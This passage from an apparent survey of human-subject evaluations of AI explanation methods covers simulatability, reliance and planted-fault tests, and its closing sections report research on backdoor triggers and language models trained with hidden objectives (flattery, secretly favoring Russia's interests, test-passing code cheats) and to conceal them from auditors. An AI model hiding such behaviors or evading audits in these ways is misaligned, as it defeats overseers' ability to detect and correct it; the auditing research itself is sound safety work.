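| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
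| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME on tabular data (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Even if no method had any effect, about one result in 20 would reach significance by chance, and neither of these would remain significant after a standard correction for 20 tests. But most of the intervals extend about ten points in each direction, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement, and it provides only weak evidence for or against these methods.

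Because the same people took each test twice, some of the improvement could come from practice. Practice probably didn't add much, though, since scores on the forward test fell slightly for three of the five methods.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues seem to have compared their trained agents with these same human results for tabular data. They presented the results as forward simulation, but the figures also include the counterfactual test, so the people and the agents did slightly different tasks.

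One of the reviews shows how explanations may help. The model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and participants had to predict its output after an edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and changed a few other words. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" large positive weights, and the edit kept both words, which correctly suggested that the prediction would stay positive. Participants got three out of six answers right before seeing explanations from LIME or Prototype, and five out of six afterward.

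The other review called a film "bittersweet", and the model rated it positive. Changing that word to "teary" and making two other edits turned the prediction negative. The Anchors rule was that "bittersweet" leads to a positive prediction, so it didn't apply to a review without that word. LIME gave every word a tiny weight, which wrongly suggested that the edits wouldn't matter. Only seven of 13 answers were right. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that no real reviewer would write some of these edited sentences, but argue that it is still worth knowing how the model handles them.

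They also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest ratings on both kinds of data. Composite averaged 5.10 on tabular data, where it improved participants' accuracy by only 0.3 points.

Hase and Bansal then checked whether people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the model's output on the edited input correctly. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for text, and −2.6 and +5.3 for tabular data. Ratings might be weakly related to accuracy, but these results don't justify using them instead of testing people's predictions.

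### Running the model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) use "simulatability" in a different sense. They gave people the entire model and asked them to calculate its output. They recruited 1,000 participants online and analyzed the answers of the 930 who said they had tried their best and passed a simple addition check.

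Each participant worked with three models. The decision tree was a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. The logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, was a worksheet with blanks to fill in. The neural network, which had one hidden layer of three units, used similar worksheets, one page per layer. Slack and colleagues trained all the models on invented data so that participants couldn't rely on outside knowledge.

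After calculating an output, participants were asked what the model would answer if one of the inputs changed slightly. They could see their earlier work but had no blanks for redoing it. They spent much less time on this question, which suggests they weren't repeating the whole calculation. The table shows how many participants answered correctly, with 95% confidence intervals adjusted for multiple tests.

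| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% (73–81%) | 77% (73–82%) | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% (59–69%) | 62% (57–67%) | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% (55–65%) | 54% (49–59%) | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Participants did no better than chance with the neural network on the changed input. Decision trees were clearly the easiest. Participants did better with logistic regression than with the neural network on the changed input, but the difference was not significant on the original input, perhaps because the worksheets for the two models were so similar.

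Slack and colleagues also wanted to predict these results without running a study, so they proposed the operation count, the number of arithmetic and logical steps a program performs when it runs the model on a given input. In a decision tree, each question adds three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and choosing a branch. In their example, an input that reaches its answer after five questions takes 17 operations, and one that reaches it after ten takes 32.

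People took longer on both questions when the operation count was higher, although for the changed input this pattern was clearest with decision trees. Accuracy fell clearly only for decision trees. Lage and colleagues had also found, with another kind of rule-based model, that complexity slowed people down without significantly affecting their accuracy. The neural networks all had higher counts than the logistic regressions, so the study can't separate the effect of the count from that of the kind of model. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Slack and colleagues suggest that the count could be used to assess other kinds of model without a user study, but the results are too limited to support that.

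The count also doesn't help in choosing between explanation methods, because it depends only on the model and the input. It is the same whether people see a helpful explanation, a misleading one or none at all.

### What a correct prediction shows about understanding

Someone can fill in Slack and colleagues' worksheets correctly without understanding the model. The question about the changed input is a better test of understanding, but people can learn to predict a model without knowing its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 23 people who were given fully correct explanations predicted at least 80% of a simulated classifier's decisions, but only 12 of them could name the pattern it used. The data were abstract curves, so some of the other 11 may have understood the pattern but been unable to describe it.

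People's confidence is a poor measure of whether they understand a model. When Hong and Roth's participants saw GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some participants switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail that was irrelevant to GPT-4's next answer.

An unfaithful explanation can still get a good score, but testing the method on several models that rely on different features can expose the problem. A method that highlighted the bottom of every photo, without using the classifier at all, would help people predict the wolf classifier, because the snow that classifier relies on is usually there. The same highlights would mislead people about a classifier that relied on ears.

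The score also covers only the kinds of input in the test. A participant who concludes that snow means "wolf" could predict the classifier perfectly on winter photos. But the classifier responded to any light background at the bottom of the photo, so the same participant would probably be wrong about a husky on a pale beach. To find out whether people have learned the actual rule, researchers need test photos on which that rule and the likely misunderstandings give different answers.

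## Measuring decisions, reliance and opinions

People who can predict a model's outputs don't necessarily make better decisions with its help, so researchers who want to know whether an explanation improves decisions have to measure the decisions themselves. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw how it weighted them or saw only its estimates. People who saw the weights of a two-feature model were better at predicting its outputs, but they didn't follow its estimates more closely. Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes.

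### Accuracy, time and reliance

In a typical decision study, participants judge cases whose right answers the researchers know, and a model recommends an answer to each one. Researchers mainly measure how often participants' final decisions are right and how long they take. They can also measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that participants follow, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that participants reject.

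Suppose people judge 100 yes-or-no cases and the model is right about 80 of them. (The numbers in this example are made up.)

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 64 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Agreement with the model | 72% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 15% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 76% | 76% |

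The explanation raises agreement with the model by eight points but doesn't change accuracy, because people accept four more of the model's right answers and four more of its wrong ones. A study that measured only agreement would make the explanation look helpful.

If p is the model's accuracy, U is under-reliance and O is over-reliance, people's accuracy is

p(1 − U) + (1 − p)(1 − O)

The same change in behavior can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the model is right. The explanation in the example would raise accuracy from 79% to about 83% if the model were right 95% of the time, but lower it from 70% to 62.5% if the model were right half the time. A test set with unusually many model errors can make a useful explanation look harmful, even if people react to each piece of advice as they would in practice.

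Suppose also that people working alone are right in 70% of cases. With the model's advice they are right in 76%, but they would reach 80% by always following it. Many researchers look for complementary performance, in which the person and the model together do better than either alone. Improving on the person alone can still be worthwhile where law or ethics requires a human to decide.

Time matters too, since people have to read the explanation. An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged may still be useful if it speeds people up, but slowing them down is a disadvantage. How much accuracy is worth giving up for speed depends on how much errors and delays matter in the task.

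### Asking for an answer before the advice

A person who gives the same wrong answer as the model may not have relied on it, because they might have made that mistake alone. Researchers can check by asking for an answer before and after showing the model's advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) used this design in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, with two measures that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed.

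Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where their first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Higher is better for both.

Casolin and colleagues asked 274 people to identify the species of birds in 12 photos. The model was right about seven, which roughly matched people's own accuracy. One group saw only the model's advice. The others also saw an attribution map, two similar photos from the training data, or those two photos with attribution maps.

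| Explanation | First accuracy | Final accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Attribution map | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photos | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

People who saw both kinds of explanation corrected more of their mistakes than people who saw none, but they also switched away from more of their right answers. They had the lowest final accuracy of the four groups. Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that any explanation improved reliance, and explanations that contained similar photos were associated with more reliance on wrong advice.

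These percentages are noisy. Since people's first answers were right about 60% of the time, each measure uses only about three photos per person, and the standard deviations range from 24 to 37 points. The researchers averaged over people instead of pooling all the photos, because pooling gives more weight to those who made more mistakes at first. They gave a score of 50% to people who had no relevant photos, which pulls the averages toward 50%.

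All four groups achieved complementary performance on average, but results differed by participants' initial accuracy. Participants who started below the model's accuracy improved with its advice but did not significantly beat it. Those who started at or above the model's accuracy did beat it, but among them only those who saw no explanation improved on their first answers, and the evidence for that improvement was weak. Few participants, then, may have done better than both the model and their unaided selves.

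Asking people for a first answer may also affect their behavior, for instance by making them reluctant to change that answer. Researchers can't calculate these measures for most existing studies, because people in those studies see the advice while making their only decision.

### Comparing with advice alone

A study needs a group that receives the model's advice without an explanation, so that researchers can tell whether the explanation or the advice helped. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) show how much this comparison matters in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*

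The study assigned 300 crowd workers to six groups of 50. Half of the groups judged from census records whether people had high incomes, and half judged from criminal records whether defendants would reoffend within two years. For each task, one group worked alone, one saw the model's prediction, and one saw the prediction with an Anchors rule that explained it. After ten practice cases, everyone judged 50 more and learned the correct answer after each. The model was correct about 84% of the time on incomes and 69% on reoffending.

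On the income task, people who saw the prediction with an explanation were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone (p < 0.001). But so were people who saw only the prediction (p < 0.01), and the two groups that saw predictions did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). Without the prediction-only group, the whole improvement would have appeared to come from the explanation. On the reoffending task, the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

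Explanations also had no significant effect on how often people followed the model or on how long they took. Of the 200 people who saw predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the model. Thirteen of those 14 did the reoffending task, where the model was weaker. Ten of them saw predictions alone, and three also saw explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small benefit.

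### Choosing a model that people can improve on

Even with the right comparison group, explanations that merely persuade can score well in a study. If the model is far more accurate than the participants, anything that makes them follow it more often will probably raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them notice its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this accuracy gap in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. The table shows three of their examples, the first from Lai and Tan and the last from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

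| Task | People alone | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Judging income (accuracy) | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 |

In all three, people would have done better by copying the model every time.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. In a study with 1,626 participants, people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered logic questions from the law school admission test. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence, which is a harder baseline to improve on than the answer alone. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

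In every condition, people working with the model did better than people or the model alone. But explanations were not significantly better than showing the model's confidence. They often made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly canceled out, as in the made-up example.

In a pilot study on the beer reviews, the 150 participants were less inclined to follow wrong advice when the display also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer, probably because it made them consider the alternative. The researchers then tried an adaptive display, which highlighted evidence for both answers only when the model's confidence was low. This display didn't significantly improve accuracy in the main study either.

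### What the pooled studies show

A meta-analysis combines results from many tasks by putting them on a common scale, here Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.5 counts as a medium-sized effect.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). About 90% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks. The table compares results with and without explanations and gives 95% confidence intervals.

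| | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations (228 effect sizes) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| With explanations (142 effect sizes) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |

The results are almost identical. But the rows mostly compare different experiments, with different tasks and models, so they are a weaker test than the direct comparisons in Alufaisan et al. and Bansal et al.

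Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy on several tasks. On bird photos, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. People who are good at a task may also be better at recognizing when the AI is wrong.

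Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, suspected that explanations look useless because participants rarely get a chance to learn when to trust them. They reanalyzed the same 74 papers and found that only ten gave participants feedback on the right answers. In results with explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better (g = 0.30, −0.18 to 0.48), although that interval includes zero.

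None of the 74 papers tested feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. The estimate for explanations with feedback uses 24 effect sizes from only four studies. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues matched the model's accuracy to people's, which by itself makes complementary performance easier. Their participants also did about as well without explanations. Berger and colleagues found the same direction of effect after accounting for other features of the studies one at a time, but they acknowledge that only an experiment could settle the question. Of the 370 effect sizes, 142 involve explanations according to the original meta-analysis and 172 according to the reanalysis.

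These studies mostly predate modern language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes. The overall pattern was the same: people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

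This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). That is the most encouraging pooled result for explanations so far, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger gain. Experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as using stronger AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as a hypothesis for future experiments.

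### What questionnaires can measure

Decision studies are expensive, so many researchers ask people for their opinion of an explanation instead. On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, by Hoffman and colleagues, people rate how much they agree that an explanation is, for example, satisfying, complete and detailed enough. On the System Causability Scale, by Holzinger and colleagues, people rate ten statements from 1 to 5, such as that they understood the explanations without needing support. The score is the total divided by 50.

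Researchers usually check whether experts consider the statements in such a scale relevant and whether people answer related statements consistently. A scale that passes may measure opinion reliably. To validate it as a measure of usefulness, researchers would have to show that explanations with higher scores lead to better performance on the task.

Opinions are more helpful for finding out what is wrong with a display. In the pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, participants asked for better explanations and were confused when the highlights didn't seem to match the model's behavior, so the researchers added explanations from experts to the main study.

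People are not always good at reporting what influenced them. Alufaisan and colleagues asked participants how they had made their decisions. Of the 200 who saw the AI's predictions, 80 said they had mainly used the data and did not mention the AI, and only 16 said they had mainly followed it. But those who mentioned the AI were about as accurate as those who didn't, and people's accuracy rose and fell with the accuracy of the predictions they happened to see.

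Confidence ratings were more informative in that study. Each person tended to be more accurate on the answers they felt surer about (r = 0.48). But Hong and Roth's results showed that an explanation that raises confidence doesn't necessarily raise accuracy.

### A benchmark of human ratings

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected 633,000 ratings of explanations of image classifiers. They applied 20 explanation methods, including attribution maps and concept explanations, to 1,000 images. Five people rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions: whether it matched how they would explain the predicted class, whether it could be trusted, whether it was easy to understand, whether people of any background could understand it, how much it changed after a light alteration of the image, and how much it changed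 after a strong one.

The first question is a direct measure of plausibility. On most of the questions, raters preferred attribution maps to concept explanations.

All the ratings came from 24 people in India, aged 19 to 37, whom the researchers had trained for the job. Another population might have different preferences. The paper reports that each person was assigned 147 explanations, but the total number of ratings implies about 4,400 each.

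The researchers then trained a program to predict the ratings, so that others could score new explanations without asking people to rate them. The program's input is either an image with the attribution map drawn over it or a sentence listing the important concepts. An existing model that handles both images and text converts the input into numbers, and a small network uses them to predict the rating. The researchers tested the program on images and explanation methods that were absent from the training data.

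The predictions from the predictor's best version had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the raters' most common answer to the question about how they would explain the class, but only 0.25 for ease of understanding. Individual raters reached 0.84 and 0.72, though the comparison favors them because their own ratings helped determine the most common answer. The predictor might be good enough to spot broad preferences, but it is a poor substitute for asking people whether a particular explanation is easy to understand.

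Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the human ratings with ROAD, a perturbation metric that replaces the pixels an attribution map marks as important or unimportant and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. If a map is faithful, replacing the pixels it marks as important should affect the confidence. The rank correlation between ROAD and the ratings on the first question was −0.05, and with three other ways of altering the pixels it never exceeded 0.08. Ratings of this kind therefore provide almost no information about faithfulness as these metrics measure it.

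The researchers interpret this as evidence that ratings and perturbation metrics measure complementary things, and they consider people well suited to judging usefulness. But the raters never used the explanations for a task, so the benchmark can't show whether the explanations they liked were useful. Choosing explanations by predicted rating alone is also risky. When the researchers adjusted an attribution method to maximize only the predicted rating, ignoring the classifier's behavior, it highlighted regions that had not mattered to the classifier and left out others that had.

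### Trust in laypeople and experts

People might trust the right explanations if they knew which ones were faithful. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested this with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Participants saw image classifications with an attribution map and a faithfulness score, and rated how strongly they would recommend or reject the model, from −2 to 2. The researchers invented the maps and scores so that they could pair a map highlighting a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image with either a very high or a very low score.

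One task used chest X-rays, on which the doctors were the experts. Another used images of male and female butterflies, and the researchers taught only the students to tell them apart. This made the students the experts, so the study could separate the effect of knowing the subject from the effect of being a doctor. In a third task, both groups learned to distinguish two species of butterfly.

Experts trusted models whose maps highlighted the relevant part of the image. For doctors judging X-rays, a relevant highlight raised the average rating by 1.81 points when the faithfulness score was high. That is reasonable, since a faithful map that highlights the wrong part of a lung is evidence of a bad model. But a relevant highlight still raised the rating by 1.11 points when the score was low, meaning the map was a poor guide to what the model had used. One doctor wrote that the heat maps mattered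 more than any score.

Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is thin. Only one of the four relevant tests was significant after correction for the number of tests, and it came from doctors judging butterflies. For students judging X-rays, a high faithfulness score raised the average rating by just 0.32 points when the highlight was relevant and 0.09 when it wasn't. (The paper gives the corrected threshold as p < 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by its 36 tests is about 0.0014, which fits the results it marks as significant.)

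## Testing whether people find planted faults

A trust rating is hard to interpret if nobody knows whether the model deserves trust. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault in a model, giving investigators an explanation tool, and counting how many find the fault. The fault may be a false cue in the training data, such as a hospital tag that appears only on X-rays of one age group. It may be a hidden trigger, such as a sticker that makes an image classifier label any photo containing it "bullfrog". In a language model, it may be a concealed behavior, such as favoring one country's interests when discussing policy.

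### Scoring the search

Researchers first have to check that the model has the planted fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a classifier on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. They then tested it on backgrounds without animals, and it predicted the animal that had been paired with the background 97% of the time.

Let D₁ be the share of investigators who find the fault with the tool, and D₀ the share who find it without the tool but with the same access to the model. The gain from the tool is D₁ − D₀. Investigators also need to examine sound models so that researchers can count false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool raises detection from 30% to 60% but also raises false alarms on sound models from 10% to 40%. The tool has made people more suspicious without making them better at telling faulty models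 from sound ones. A tool could also speed up the search, but the main results of the studies below are success rates or ratings.

Researchers who plant a fault in a model can check whether people found it, whereas people's opinions of the model are ambiguous. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), participants called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased, so a favorable rating could mean that someone missed the bias or didn't mind it. Agreement with a model's predictions is ambiguous too, because people may agree with a faulty model when it happens to be right.

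### False cues in image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues checked whether attribution maps pointed to the planted backgrounds. For a model that relies on the background, they compared the maps from 15 methods with two kinds of reference map, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. The first kind was each method's own map of the background without an animal, and the scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. The second kind marked the whole background and none of the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and two scored below 0.1.

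They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog breed classifiers. Participants saw photos, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. Some would still have recommended a model that relied on image backgrounds, but its median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model.

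Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, with medians of 1 or 2, but mostly because its predictions were wrong. In a separate test, the maps had looked similar whether or not an image's training label was correct. Everyone in the study saw maps, so it can't measure how much the maps helped.

A later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added a control group that saw only predictions. The researchers told some of the 200 participants about possible false cues and left the others to discover them. Besides attribution maps and TCAV, they tested a method that shows which training examples most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median recommendation on a scale from 1 to 5.

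| | Not told: sound model | Not told: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who knew about the possible cues and saw TCAV results rejected the faulty model. The researchers conclude that none of the methods is effective when the cue is unknown. That may be slightly too harsh, because people who had not been told about the cues rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one if they saw attribution maps or TCAV, while the control group rated both the same. But a median rating of 3 is unlikely to stop anyone from deploying the model.

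The results are weak partly because an attribution map can't highlight a hospital tag on an X-ray that has none, so an investigator who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at the right X-rays. The maps can also raise false alarms, since they often highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task.

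### Synthetic animals with a known answer

Sixt and colleagues asked people what a model relied on, rather than whether they would recommend it. They generated images of two invented animals that differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, color and the shape of the body parts also gave clues to which animal was shown. Because the images were synthetic, they could change one attribute at a time and measure the effect on the model.

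The comparison group saw 50 images sorted by how confidently the model classified them. A second group saw counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change to move the model toward either answer. A third saw automatically discovered concepts, illustrated by images with highlighted regions. Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the 192 of 240 participants who remained after exclusions.

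| | Overall | Legs (relevant) | Color (relevant) | Shape (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) | Posture (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted images | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorted images (p = 0.441). With counterfactuals, more people noticed that color mattered, but more also wrongly thought that the background did, and these effects offset each other in the average. The counterfactual images had slight changes in the background, which some participants took as evidence that it mattered. People who saw concepts scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, and were confused when the highlights covered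 the whole animal.

Before the main study, the researchers tested the sorted images on 50 people. Only 49% of those they kept in the analysis recognized the role of color, so a ceiling effect was not the problem here.

Deciding which features count as relevant takes some judgment, even when the answer is supposed to be known. Changing the shape flipped 3.9% of the model's predictions, only slightly more than the 3.6% flipped by bending the animal's body. Shape counts as relevant because changing it shifted the model's output in a consistent direction, while bending the body did not.

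### Hidden triggers

Attribution maps need an image to explain, so they are of little use if nobody has a photo containing the trigger. Feature synthesis methods instead generate images that push the network toward a chosen answer, in the hope that the trigger will appear in them. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier and tested nine such methods, including two of their own. The triggers were small patches, visual styles such as wood grain, or ordinary objects. For example, a fork anywhere in a photo could make the classifier answer "cicada".

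The researchers recruited 1,000 people and split them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For each trigger, participants picked from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People using the best methods did clearly better than that, but no method helped people find the triggers more than half the time. The group that saw all the images did best, though not significantly so. No method succeeded in revealing the visual styles.

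The researchers also tested 16 attribution methods on an easier task, locating a trigger patch in images that already contained one. Most struggled to do better than an edge detector, which outlines shapes in a picture without using the classifier.

### Auditing language models

In an auditing game, investigators search a model for a concealed behavior without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a language model whose hidden objective was to please the program that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. SAEs were one of several techniques used in the game, and four teams are too few to show how much any one technique helped. Participants also can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

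AuditBench makes the game repeatable by using a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. As in Hullman and colleagues' audit of toxic training data, no people took part. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, making up citations and secretly favoring Russia's interests. They trained four versions of the model for each behavior, 56 in total. Two were trained on conversations showing the behavior and two on documents describing it. They then trained all 56 not to disclose the behavior, using a weaker or a stronger method.

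The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), the investigator made ten guesses about the behavior, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate | Gain over chat alone |
|---|---|---|
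| None | 35.5% | |
| Continuing raw text, with automatic prompts | 58.0% | +22.5 points |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2% | +17.7 points |
| Continuing an answer already begun, with automatic prompts | 51.6% | +16.1 points |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% | −4.6 points |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% | −13.2 points |

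The three best tools only give the investigator more of the model's outputs, so they aren't explanations in the sense used here. They worked because a second language model wrote many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the three tools did no better than chat alone.

Five other tools, including SAEs and the honesty tool in the table, read or changed the model's activations. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. A study that used only the first kind of model would have made these tools look much better.

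### Good evidence that investigators fail to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools separately from the investigator, by asking a language model to guess the behavior from a tool's output or to judge whether the output was strong evidence. Tools that did well in these tests did not always help the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. Adebayo and colleagues found something similar with people in 2020. Attribution maps reflected the planted background, but participants remained unsure about the model.

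Sometimes the investigator didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the audits where it could continue raw text, it never tried to. Other tools distracted it. For example, the honesty tool often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

The investigator could also see relevant evidence and fail to draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and didn't look for this kind of cheating. But for a model that was skeptical of AI regulation, SAEs raised the number of successful audits from 1 to 8 out of 16, and two of the tools with automatic prompts reached 15.

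### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Planting a fault tends to create a strong link between the cue and the response, so Casper and colleagues warn that planted faults may be much easier to find than real bugs. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) had cautioned that results from such tests might not transfer to real situations.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. (A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault.) They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods, and tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely with the training method, and the best method for one quirk was often not the best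 for another.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models, called students, on the outputs of the first ones. The students showed the quirks about as often as the first models did. But an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations, revealed the quirk in only 16.3% of tests on students, compared with 41.1% on directly trained models. Some of the success on directly trained models may therefore come from traces left by direct training. The main tests also let the tools compare each model with its original version, which an auditor looking for a natural fault may not have. The researchers recommend that benchmarks use many training methods, include student models, and report how strongly each model shows its fault.

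Careless planting can also make a fault harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 models with the same quirks. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Damage from training may have hidden the quirks, though the correlation doesn't prove it, so when a tool fails, the cause may be a damaged model rather than a weak tool. Wang and colleagues propose checking that a model has kept its general abilities and that its reasoning and activations still look natural.

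The most direct way to answer the objection is to study behaviors that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an AI agent to find unexpected behaviors in responses to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function's outputs in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30.

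The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. SAEs, activation oracles and a tool that writes descriptions of activations had all helped in earlier audits of planted behaviors, but none improved Opus's predictions. Results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk is easy to notice because it often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behavior is usually something in the prompt, and the tools rarely describe how it leads to the behavior.

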